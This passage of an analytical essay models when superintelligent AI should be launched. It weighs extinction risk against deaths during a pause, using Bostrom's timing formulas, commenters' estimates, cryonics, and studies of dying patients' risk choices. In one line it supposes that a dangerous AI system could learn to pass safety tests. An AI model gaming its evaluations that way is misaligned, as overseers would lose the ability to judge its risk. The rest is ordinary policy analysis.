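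All this evidence concerns how much money people will give up to reduce a risk. The one-year rule trades some deaths now for a lower chance of many deaths later. Drug regulators make a trade closer to this when they hold back a promising medicine for another trial while patients die waiting. They often choose to wait, but a bad drug doesn't kill everyone, and regulators have good evidence that trials catch bad drugs.

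### How short forecasts change the argument

Knight Lee thought the selfish case for speeding up had become far weaker. That case depends on how many people would die before the launch. If superintelligence were 40 years away, about half of the people alive today would die before it arrived, and bringing it forward could save many of them. If it is two or three years away, only about 2% will die first, and a healthy person in their thirties has less than a 1% chance of dying in that time.

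That 2% risk of dying during the wait is also the most that launching sooner could avoid. If a launch in three years would carry a 10% risk, launching today would be a mistake at any risk above about 12%. When the wait was 40 years, a person could have accepted a much larger increase in risk for an immediate launch.

Expecting the launch soon weakens the case against pausing only a little. A one-year pause means one more year of deaths whether the launch would otherwise come in three years or in 30. Somewhat fewer of the people now alive would die during the pause if the launch is near, because in 30 years they will be older and more likely to die in any given year. But even now, a year's delay means more than 60 million deaths. The risk to each person is small, but Barnett's argument is based on concern for others, since he says he cares about basically everyone on Earth.

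A commenter called Jono suggested cryonics for people who would die before the launch. If cryonics works, those people lose much less by waiting. Barnett replied that he could not realistically persuade everyone on Earth to sign up, and that growing old and sick is bad even for someone who is later revived. Greenblatt agreed that cryonics makes little difference to the overall comparison.

The deaths during a pause are a good argument against pauses that achieve little. They are a much weaker argument against a short pause at the right moment, which Greenblatt expects to reduce the risk a lot because AI progress is fast. If AI improves slowly, researchers have time to work with each new generation of systems anyway, so an extra year adds less.

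The length of the pause also matters. If governments announced a one-year pause but it lasted 20 years, about 18% of people would die in the meantime, assuming a death rate of 1% a year. If only the chance of reaching utopia counts, even eliminating a 10% extinction risk would not make up for those deaths.

Some people might accept such a long delay anyway. Greenblatt guessed that people with a common-sense view who care only about those now alive would postpone the launch forever if it would kill between 5% and 20% of humanity on average, even if waiting could never make it safer. He was very unsure of these figures, which are far below Bostrom's 97%. People with this view must therefore either value the extra centuries much less than Bostrom does in his model or be far more cautious about risking the lives they already have.

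## Choosing the launch date when risk falls and people keep dying

If delaying launch by a year is worth it now, humanity must decide a year later whether to delay again. Safety work may remove a lot of risk at first, but it removes less as the risk falls, and people go on dying in the meantime. At some point humanity should stop waiting and launch. In Bostrom's timing model, the best launch date for a gamble that starts with a 50% chance of death ranges from today to about 20 years away, depending on how fast safety improves and how many people die each year.

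### The timing formula

Bostrom keeps the two hazards from his go/no-go model, *m*₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a success. He adds an extinction risk that starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same proportion, *g*, every year. The risk of a launch after *t* years is then

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × exp(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, it goes from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%, and *r* is about 0.105. A person's expected further years of life, if the launch happens at time *t*, are

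*E*(*t*) = (1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the ordinary years before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date is the one where a little more waiting gains as much as it loses. Someone who waits another year has a chance *m*₀ of dying, which costs them a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. In return the risk falls by about *r* × *p*, and they also get the ordinary year, which is worth *m*₁ of a 1,400-year life. Gain and loss are equal when

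*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

This is the stopping risk, the level at which waiting is no longer worth it. The time it takes the risk to fall that far is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the launch should happen at once.

If the risk of dying in the launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%. In the first year, waiting makes the launch about five percentage points safer, while deaths during the wait lower the chance of reaching utopia by just over one point. By the end of the wait, the yearly gain and loss are both about two points. Out of 100 people alive today, 21 would die during the wait, 15 on average would die in the launch, and 64 would reach utopia, compared with 50 if the launch happened today. Waiting raises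 expected years of life from 700 to 910.

The formula for the risk level at which to launch does not include the starting risk. Someone who starts at 99% waits almost 16 years and someone who starts at 20% waits eight months, but both launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. Once the risk is down to 20%, its earlier level no longer matters, because neither launching nor waiting can save the people who died while it was falling.

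In this model, someone should launch immediately if the initial risk is below 18.6%. For example, safety work would halve a 10% risk in less than seven years, but about 15 in every 100 people would die during that time, and halving the risk would save only five.

A commenter under Bostrom's post feared an infinite regress, in which a planner who runs the model each year always gets the answer "wait three more years" and never launches. That would happen if the risk stayed the same. But the risk falls over time, so a planner told to wait 9.4 years will find a year later that 8.4 years remain.

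### Fast and slow safety progress

The table shows the best wait for several speeds of safety progress. Most of the waits come from Bostrom, and the stopping risks follow from his formula.

| Fall in risk per year | Stopping risk | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
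| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the error in Bostrom's table, and the formula also gives 31.4.

Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, ten years of work would reduce a 50% risk to 49.5% while more than a fifth of the population died. If it falls by 90% a year, the work is nearly finished within two years. The longest waits come at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years to reduce the risk substantially.

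With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a wait of at most about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 7.5% a year. If that risk falls by less than 2.3% a year, the launch should happen at once. If the risk doesn't fall, the stopping risk is 97%, the same as the break-even risk for launching now or never, and anyone who starts above 97% should never launch.

Much therefore depends on *r*, which nobody has measured. Greenblatt's guess that a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of a takeover by a third or a half implies that the risk falls by 18% to 29% a year. Barnett expects a pause to achieve very little, which corresponds to the rates near the top of the table. At those rates, launching immediately is best in the model even if the risk is 50%, far higher than he estimates.

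### The death rate is too high for the near future

Bostrom assumes a 2.5% annual risk of death, about three times the actual rate of 0.76% implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The difference hardly mattered when the alternative was never launching, but it matters a great deal when choosing a launch date, because the harm of waiting is the number of people who die in the next few years.

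With an annual death rate of 0.76% in the formula, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% more than doubles, to about 20 years, and the risk at which to launch falls to 6%. But this overcorrects, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, and babies born later won't lower it.

A better estimate lies between the two. Suppose the death rate starts at 0.76% and rises by 3.7% a year, which makes the average remaining life 40 years. The stopping rule is the same, except that it uses the death rate at the time.

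| Yearly death rate while waiting | Wait from 50% | Risk at launch | Wait from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 9.4 years | 19% | None |
| 0.76%, rising as people age | 15 years | 10% | 3.5 years |
| 0.76%, constant | 20 years | 6% | 4.7 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, the exact launch date matters less than these figures suggest. With the rising death rate, 77% of people reach utopia if the launch comes after 15 years, and about 75% do if it comes after 9.4 or 20 years. Launching today is much worse, because only 50% would survive. If the risk starts at 10%, however, accounting for the rising death rate changes the decision from launching at once to waiting more than three years.

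Another commenter found a similar result with Bostrom's original hazard. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations could wait 11 years instead, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

### Impatience can delay the launch or hurry it

Time discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch could bring, but hardly changes the value of the next few years, which a failed launch would take away. Adding the discount rate ρ to the denominator changes the stopping risk to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*). A 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait in the 50/50 case from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

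Discounting has a much larger effect when safety improves slowly. If the risk falls by 1% a year, someone who discounts at 3% should wait 29 years before taking a 50/50 gamble, while someone who doesn't discount should take it now. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, the person who discounts should wait 142 years, longer than anyone alive today will live.

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, a higher discount rate brings the launch forward instead of delaying it, because an impatient person dislikes postponing the improvement. The table gives the best wait when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

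| Discount rate | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

A better life in utopia justifies an earlier launch, but only up to a point. At a discount rate of 3%, a person should wait 4.1 years if life in utopia is ten times as good, and about 3.6 years if it is infinitely good. Some delay remains worthwhile because a better utopia makes it more important to survive to reach it, and for the first few years safety work raises that chance faster than ordinary deaths lower it. With Bostrom's middle setting for diminishing value, a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, the wait is 8.4 years.

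### Before and after the capability exists

So far the model assumes that humanity could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a later version, which divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can build a system ready for launch. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and the launch.

He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, because researchers would have the real system. They could run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to help with the research. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow. In his main scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls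 by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

The table gives his results for two scenarios, one in which the capability exists now and one in which it would normally arrive in five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then. In the last column, the planner can bring the capability forward. All the results use a 3% discount rate, his middle setting for diminishing value, and a life twice as good after success.

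| Risk if launched today | Best pause, capability exists now | Best pause, capability in five years | Best launch date if the planner can hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months from now |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9 months | 1.3 years from now |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years from now |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 7.2 years from now |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 10 years from now |

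At a starting risk of 50%, the planner should skip Phase 1 if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. About as many people die during a year of delay in either phase, but the delay improves safety far more once the system exists. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, the planner should no longer hurry through Phase 1, because its slow safety progress is needed too.

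The waits of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in the table because they are exactly the points at which Bostrom assumes that progress slows down. The best pause is therefore brief mostly because of the assumed schedule, and it would be longer if the fast period lasted four years. The idea behind the schedule is plausible, and Greenblatt's case for a well-timed pause relies on a similar one, but there is no evidence yet for the particular rates.

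The case for hurrying also assumes that researchers will make the same rapid progress in Phase 2 however little they learned in Phase 1. If they arrive without the tools or experience to study the system, their progress may be slower. The case also depends on developers actually stopping. One commenter called this "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the car-racing film, because it means accelerating towards the cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

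Bostrom thinks people have little influence over the length of Phase 1, which depends on technical difficulty and competition between companies. There may also be little of Phase 1 left to skip. If AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives within a year or two, the first scenario in the table is closer to the present than the second, and the main decision is how long to pause.

### Testing the system first

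A planner who is unsure of the risk can learn about it during the pause. Bostrom models this with a system whose risk at the start of Phase 2 is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The average risk before any testing is therefore 50%.

Researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. The system's chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five. If researchers ran a test at the start, a pass would lower the planner's average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

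The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date. In the scenario where the capability exists now, Bostrom finds that the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose true starting risk is 1% and 8.9 years for one at 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety improves faster in the later years, testing instead shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because planners can launch early when a system keeps passing, but the risk is slightly higher.

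The overall gain is small, at most 3.6% in the scenarios he tried, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. They separate terrible systems from others but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests could be more useful if researchers could also use them to learn what to fix. They could also do harm if a dangerous system learned to pass them, which the model leaves out. Testing only helps if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

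### How a pause could go wrong

All these calculations treat the launch date as something a planner can simply set. Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- It comes too early, achieves nothing, and makes people unwilling to pause later when it would help.
- Warnings go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to those who gave them.
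- Regulators add paperwork that slows useful products and crowds out real safety work.
- Development moves underground, to less cooperative countries, or into military programmes that the rules exempt.
- Countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating, and rivalry gets worse.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- Enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus, which pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
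- The economy suffers, activists turn to violence, or AI companies unite to play down the risks.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- A short pause turns into a permanent ban.

A commenter replied that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also cover chips and algorithms and would end only with broad agreement. That is true, but someone deciding whether to support a pause has to allow for the chance that it will fail.

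A pause could become a permanent ban, and this danger is fairly easy to add to the model. In Bostrom's main scenario, a pause of 1.3 years lowers a 50% risk to 26%. Based on expected years of life and today's death rate, the pause is worth attempting unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above about a third. For someone who starts at a 10% risk, the limit is about 4%. A permanent ban is therefore a much more serious concern for people who think the risk is low than for people who put it at 50%.

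Bostrom describes two ways a pause might never end. People may keep putting off the launch because its danger is always immediate, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but never does. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, because others replace them by the time they are old. Competition would probably prevent both, unless a single company or an international body controlled the launch.

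He thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. In his scenario, a pause of 3.6 months would reduce a 50% risk to about 35%, and getting it down to 26% would take another year. To pause for that extra year, the leader would need its rivals to stop too, either voluntarily or because a government made them. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

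### If ordinary life becomes safer or more dangerous

The best launch date also depends on background mortality. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years with Bostrom's original hazard. Halving the death rate lengthens the wait to 15 years, and doubling it shortens the wait to about four.

Medicine that stopped ageing without superintelligence would have the largest effect on the launch date. If people could already expect to live 1,400 years, they would have no extra lifespan to gamble for, and someone who cared only about length of life should wait until the risk had practically vanished. An impatient person who expected a better life after the launch would still launch eventually. When Bostrom assumes that the death rate falls to this level at the start of Phase 2, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a discount rate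 of 3%, and to about 15 years at 1.5%.

People could change their plans before the treatment arrives. Bostrom imagines them becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then delay the launch for 50 years and face a smaller risk of death during the delay than people now face over ten years.

As commenters such as DaystarEld complained, Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is, so the cells in his tables that favour an immediate launch assume the chance is close to zero. A defender of the paper pointed to the scenarios with lower death rates, but those show what would follow from a breakthrough, not how likely one is.

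The objection is fair, and how much it matters depends on how fast safety is improving. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of a cure for ageing that reaches everyone, or about one in four over 30 years. In the formula for the stopping risk, this chance adds to *r*, because a cure spares people the launch risk just as safety work does. The best wait in the 50/50 case grows only from 9.4 to about 10 years. But if safety improves by just 1% a year, a 2% yearly chance of a cure changes the answer from launching at once to waiting about 12 years.

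Bostrom allows that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research. He takes this as another reason to pause late rather than early, because medical researchers would have better AI available during a later pause.

He thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around that time, they would more likely rise than fall. AI systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons, make huge swarms of armed drones possible, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a war. When he doubles the death rate during Phase 2, the best pause falls from 6.3 to 2.6 years if the initial risk is 80%, but stays at 1.3 years if it is 50%.

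Rare disasters have a small effect on the best launch date. A 1% yearly chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity would add only 0.1 percentage points to the annual death rate and shorten the 9.4-year wait by about four months. Even then, the risk of war is a reason to launch earlier only if superintelligence would remove it. One commenter doubted that it would, asking why more advanced AI should be expected to reduce such dangers rather than add to them.

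### Waiting in cryonic suspension

Jono, a commenter under Grace's post, proposed cryonics, which would let people wait for the launch after they had died. Jono added that anyone who doubts their local cryonics service can work on improving it before turning to "potentially catastrophic solutions". Jono also noted that investing in cryonics is far from universal among people who want to speed up AI, and suspected that they are not really looking at where they are steering.

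Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, compared cryonics directly with Bostrom's argument. If a large chance of death is worth accepting for a small chance of a very long life, then cryonics is worth trying even if it will probably fail. People are preserved only after they have died of something else, and nobody else has to take the risk.

This is hard to fault as advice to an individual who can afford it. For the whole population, the best launch date depends on how many people would be preserved. If everyone who died were preserved, and revival after a successful launch worked half the time, the best wait in the 50/50 case would grow from 9.4 to about 17 years. If one person in a thousand were preserved, the best wait would hardly change.

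Another commenter called it absurd to launch immediately at a 50% risk, with safety improving by 1% a year, if a superintelligence could probably recover minds from preserved brains. Under the formula, the commenter is right if everyone who dies is preserved and revival works more than about 54% of the time. Nobody has revived a preserved person, so any estimate of the success rate is a guess. Preservation is also far from universal, which Bostrom attributes partly to the fact that it cuts people off from everyone they know.

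Barnett did not expect to persuade everyone to sign up for cryonics, and he told Jono that he would support both cryonics and faster AI. Low uptake is a good reason not to rely on cryonics alone, but it does not show that money is better spent on speeding up AI. Greenblatt suggested that very cheap cryonics might save lives at about a twentieth of the current cost, which could make it a better cause than speeding up AI, even for people who strongly favour doing so.

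## A person with little time left: the patient who would die within the year

The best launch dates given so far are for an average person with about 40 years left. Riggs advised most people against the 50/50 gamble but made an exception for a terminally ill patient who would otherwise die within the year. He was right about this patient, who can ignore most of the disputes about patience and caution that divide healthy people. But humanity as a whole is not in that position, and very few individuals are.

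### One year against 1,400

Suppose the patient has one year left on average, and a successful launch would give them the same 1,400 years as everyone else. If every year counts equally, the break-even risk of death from launching, compared with never launching, is 1 − 1/1,400, or about 99.9%.

A bounded value of years and a 3% discount rate each made the coin flip a bad bet for a person with 40 years left, but they barely change the result for the patient. On the bounded curve used earlier, one year is worth 2% of the most that any life can be worth, so the break-even risk is 98%. Discounting at 3% reduces the 1,400 years to about 33, but the patient risks only one year to get them, so the break-even risk is 97%.

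| Years left without a launch | Every year equal | Bounded, 1 − exp(−*L*/50) | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98% | 97% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 90% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 82% | 76% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 67% | 62% |
| 40 | 97% | 45% | 44% |
| 60 | 96% | 30% | 34% |

The three views differ by three percentage points for a person with one year left, and by more than 60 points for a person with 60 years left. On either of the more cautious views, the coin flip becomes acceptable once a person has fewer than about 32 to 35 years left, a group that includes many people in their fifties who feel well.

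The result for the patient is similar even if we assume much more caution. If the 50 in the bounded curve were 17, a person with 40 years left would refuse even a 10% risk, but the same person with one year left should accept a risk of up to 94%.

The speed of a cure matters much more to the patient than to healthy people. If rejuvenation came three years after a successful launch, about 93% of people with 40 years left would live to receive it, compared with 5% of patients with one year left. At a 3% discount rate, the patient's break-even risk would fall from 97% to 92% if the cure took one year. If the cure took five years, the break-even risk would fall to 16%, because fewer than one in a hundred such patients would live to receive it. If every year counted equally, the break-even risk in the five-year case would still be 90%, but only because a tiny chance of 1,400 years of life outweighs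 everything else.

Riggs's patient, who is certain to die within the year, would gain no life from a cure that came in the second year, and so should accept no risk for it. Dying patients could take treatments before they were fully tested, which would shorten the delay. But the very high figures in the table assume that a successful launch saves the patient almost at once.

### Waiting with little time left

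The patient also gains little from waiting for a safer launch. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Even if a year of safety work removed the risk entirely, a patient with one year left on average would have a 37% chance of living until the launch, compared with a 50% chance of surviving a launch today.

The timing formula gives the best wait for other people if their yearly chance of dying stays constant.

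| Years left without a launch | Best wait from 50% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 90% |
| 5 | None | 65% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

Launching at once is best for anyone with less than about nine years left to live, or about seven years with discounting at 3%. A person with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years and would then face a 13% risk, but the patient would die before that later launch.

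Faster safety work can give even the patient a reason to wait. In Bostrom's main scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in the first months after developers have a working system. A patient with a year left, facing a 50% risk, should wait about a month. This raises their chance of reaching utopia by less than half a percentage point compared with launching at once.

The number of years left can be a misleading guide, however. A patient who is certain to live for eleven months and die in the twelfth should wait the full eleven months, because the risk from AI falls from 50% to about 45% and they have no chance of dying in the meantime. Doctors cannot give prognoses this exact, but the example shows that a person deciding whether to wait should look at their chance of dying soon. For healthy people, that chance is much lower than their remaining life expectancy suggests.

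### Death rates at 30, 60 and 80

In rich countries, roughly one person in 1,000 dies in the year after turning 30, one in 100 in the year after turning 60, and one in 20 in the year after turning 80. These figures are rounded and vary by country and sex. Between 30 and 80, the death rate rises by about 8% with each year of age, doubling roughly every nine years.

A constant death rate hides this. It would give a 30-year-old with an expected 50 years left a 2% chance of dying each year, about 20 times the real figure at that age. The next table compares the best wait under a constant death rate with the best wait under one that rises with age, again for an AI risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

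| Age | Chance of dying this year | Years left | Best wait, constant rate | Best wait, rate rising with age | Risk at launch, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 50 | 11 years | 23 years | 4% |
| 60 | 1% | 23 | 5 years | 10 years | 17% |
| 80 | 5% | 10 | 5 months | 3 years | 37% |

Realistic death rates lengthen the wait at every age, adding the most years for the young. The 30-year-old should wait until their early fifties. That would give them a 90% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% if the launch happened today.

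The 80-year-old gains much less from waiting three years, which raises their chance of reaching utopia only from 50% to 54%. Launching immediately would be the better choice if the risk fell by less than about 5% a year.

If the risk starts at 50%, launching at once is best only for people whose yearly chance of dying is above about 11%. People in ordinary health for their age do not reach that level until their late eighties. Riggs's exception therefore covers people with a fatal illness and the very old, but not most retired people.

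### The dead-anyway effect

The dead-anyway effect is part of what makes the patient different. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) gave it this name in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, where they found that a rational person who is already likely to die will often pay more than someone at lower risk to reduce their chance of dying by the same amount. Money is usually worth less to people once they are dead, so someone who will probably die anyway gives up little by spending it.

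In their model, a person has wealth *w*, which is worth *D*(*w*) to them if they die and *A*(*w*) if they live. They face a chance *q* of dying and can pay to reduce it by *c*. The most they would pay is the amount *x* that leaves them no better or worse off:

(*q* − *c*) × *D*(*w* − *x*) + (1 − *q* + *c*) × *A*(*w* − *x*) = *q* × *D*(*w*) + (1 − *q*) × *A*(*w*).

In the paper's example, *w* is 50, *D* is the logarithm of wealth, and *A* is ten plus five times that logarithm. A person with a 25% chance of dying would pay 15.7, or 31% of their wealth, to lower it by 6.25 points to 18.75%. The payment for a reduction of this size depends on the starting risk. The person would pay 27% of their wealth to eliminate a 6.25% risk, and 72% for a 6.25% chance of survival if they were otherwise certain to die.

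Many people's instincts go the other way. Pratt and Zeckhauser cite a Russian roulette problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people value removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun more than removing one of four. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four, because the three remaining bullets leave them an even chance of dying, which makes money worth less to them.

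An opposing effect, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the high-payment effect, limits what one person will spend. Each payment leaves the person poorer, so the next is harder to afford. A community near a toxic waste dump might together pay $1 million to remove a 10% chance that one of its members dies, but a single person who faced the whole 10% would hardly pay that much.

The dead-anyway effect also depends on whether people can buy annuities or life insurance, which let them move money between the futures in which they live and the futures in which they die. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), a working-paper version of Breyer and Felder's *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2005), points out that the original explanation assumes people cannot buy either. Pratt and Zeckhauser themselves proved that if these markets were complete and fair, a group's total willingness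 to pay would no longer depend on how its members share the risk.

No such market exists for years of life. A patient cannot sell the coming year or leave it to their children, so the same logic applies fully to the launch. In a 50/50 launch, the patient gives up half a year on average, while a person with 40 years left gives up 20 years. Both have the same 50% chance of gaining 1,400 years.

### What patients choose when death is near

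The reasoning so far describes what a dying person should do if they want as many good years as possible. Studies suggest that real patients do not always put this first. One of the earliest concerns a choice like the one in Bostrom's surgery analogy. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery might give a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy, but it carried an immediate risk of death, to which the patients were quite averse. When the researchers combined the patients' attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy appeared to be the better treatment for several of them.

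The interviews may have made these patients look more cautious than they were. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982) explain in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* that the method asked people to consider gambles with a 50% chance of "dying immediately". They suspected that a 50% chance of dying in a week might produce bolder answers. A patient whose religion forbids suicide might also reject any gamble with a 50% chance of instant death. Fear and denial soon after a diagnosis could push the answers in either direction.

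A failed launch would kill immediately, at least in the models here, so the wording that troubles Bursztajn and Hamm describes the launch accurately. If a week's delay would change a patient's mind, they may want time to say goodbye and settle their affairs. The length of the week is probably not the reason, since it is only 2% of the year they have left. Developers could give patients that time by announcing the launch a month ahead, although about 8% of patients with a year left would die during the month.

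When the bad outcome is less abrupt, many patients do gamble. Darius Lakdawalla of the University of Southern California and his co-authors asked 150 people in treatment for cancer to choose between a treatment that would keep them alive for 18 months and one with an even chance of adding three years or nothing. Both average 18 months, so the choice is close to a much smaller version of the double-or-die coin flip that Bostrom thinks few people would accept. According to Medical Xpress' *Cancer patients prefer risky treatments with larger rewards to 'safe bets'* (2012), 77% chose the gamble.

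Two of the co-authors worked for the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, which also co-sponsored the journal issue. A company that sells cancer drugs benefits if insurers believe patients will pay for a small chance of long survival. The survey's bad outcome was milder than a failed launch of superintelligent AI, because patients who got "no additional survival" would still live as long as they would have without the treatment.

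A later study found more limited support for gambling. In *Valuing Hope with Cancer Treatments Independent of Survival Gains*, Reed, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 200 people with current or past cancer to make ten choices between imaginary treatments. Each treatment offered a 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% chance of living ten years, and the researchers adjusted how long patients would otherwise live so that average survival stayed at two, three or five years. Participants valued a 10% chance of ten years at about $12,400 more than a guaranteed survival time equal to the same average. They valued a 5% chance at about $6,000 more, though the margin of error just included zero, and showed no preference for a 20% chance.

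Participants rarely chose the 20% gamble because of what happened to the other 80% of patients. ISPOR's *How Much Is Hope Worth?*, a commentary from a professional society for health economics, explains that when average survival was two years, those patients would live only about a month. Preferences varied a great deal, and one of the four groups the researchers identified disliked the gambles more as the chance of long survival rose.

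These refusals are weak evidence against the 50/50 launch, because nobody in these studies was offered centuries of life. Someone with the bounded curve would also choose two certain years over a 20% chance of ten. Yet they should give up the same two years for a chance of 1,400, even if the launch carried a risk of up to 96%.

Patients also appear willing to pay a lot for more time. Seabury, Goldman and colleagues (2012) estimated that terminally ill patients valued therapy for cancer that had spread at 23 times its cost on average, based on the treatments they chose (*Patients Value Metastatic Cancer Therapy More Highly Than Is Typically Shown*). The dead-anyway effect may explain part of this, because people who expect to die soon have few other uses for their money. High spending therefore does not prove that a dying person values a month of life more than a healthy person does.

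Willingness to take physical risks near death varies too. *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life* describes a survey of 377 HIV-negative and 96 HIV-positive people who imagined having less than six months to live. Of the HIV-positive respondents who answered, 71% would try an experimental and probably high-risk treatment to help find a cure for HIV, compared with 41% of the HIV-negative respondents. The stated purpose was to help others, so the answers do not show how much risk people would take to save themselves.

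### Old and ill people who guard their time

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, partly because they have less to lose. The hospital patients aged 80 or older mentioned earlier cast some doubt on the assumption that such people find their own lives poor. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed 414 of these patients at four medical centres for *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but on average the patients thought a year in their current health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health.

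The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* adds that 41% would give up no time, although a fifth of the patients were in pain at least half the time. Tsevat suggested that people adapt to illnesses they had once thought unbearable. Relatives often failed to see this, and about a fifth of the people who would make decisions for the patients underestimated how much the patients valued their present lives by the equivalent of at least three months in a year.

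These patients chose between health and time without any risk, so their answers do not show that they would refuse the launch. Someone who will not trade a month of life for better health clearly wants to live, and a successful launch offers far more life. The study also excluded terminally ill people, so it provides little direct evidence about Riggs's patient.

Other patients give up time quite readily. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, a systematic review, covers a survey in which patients chose between 24 months on a combination immunotherapy that has severe side effects in about a third of cases and three pain-free months without treatment for the tumour. Patients split evenly, while 80% of physicians chose the 24 months. In another survey in the review, 42% of patients thought six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one extra month of life,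 compared with 18% of physicians. Doctors judging by their own preferences would have overestimated patients' willingness to accept treatment for more time in the first survey and underestimated it in the second.

*States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) cites studies in which many people, and in some cases most, judged conditions such as severe dementia to be worse than dying. Riggs made a similar exception for people whose lives are net-negative. But in the study of patients over 80, only 6% would have given up a year in their current health for two weeks or less in excellent health. People imagining an illness they don't have may also not foresee how they would adapt to it.

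None of this evidence refutes the break-even figures for the patient. To refuse the 50/50 launch, a patient who discounts at 3% would have to value their last year at about 17 times an ordinary year of the life that success would bring. On the bounded curve, the figure is about 25. *The Value of Life at the End of Life* (2021) observes that people who fully accept their mortality still place a huge value on a little more life, so multiples like these are not absurd. But if the last year is precious because of the people the patient would spend it with, a successful launch would give the patient many more years with them.

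The fear of immediate death that McNeil and colleagues found is probably the strongest reason to doubt the model here. In the calculations, a death today counts only as the loss of one year. A patient may reasonably also care about how and when they die, and refusing the gamble for that reason is not a miscalculation.

### Is humanity a dying patient?

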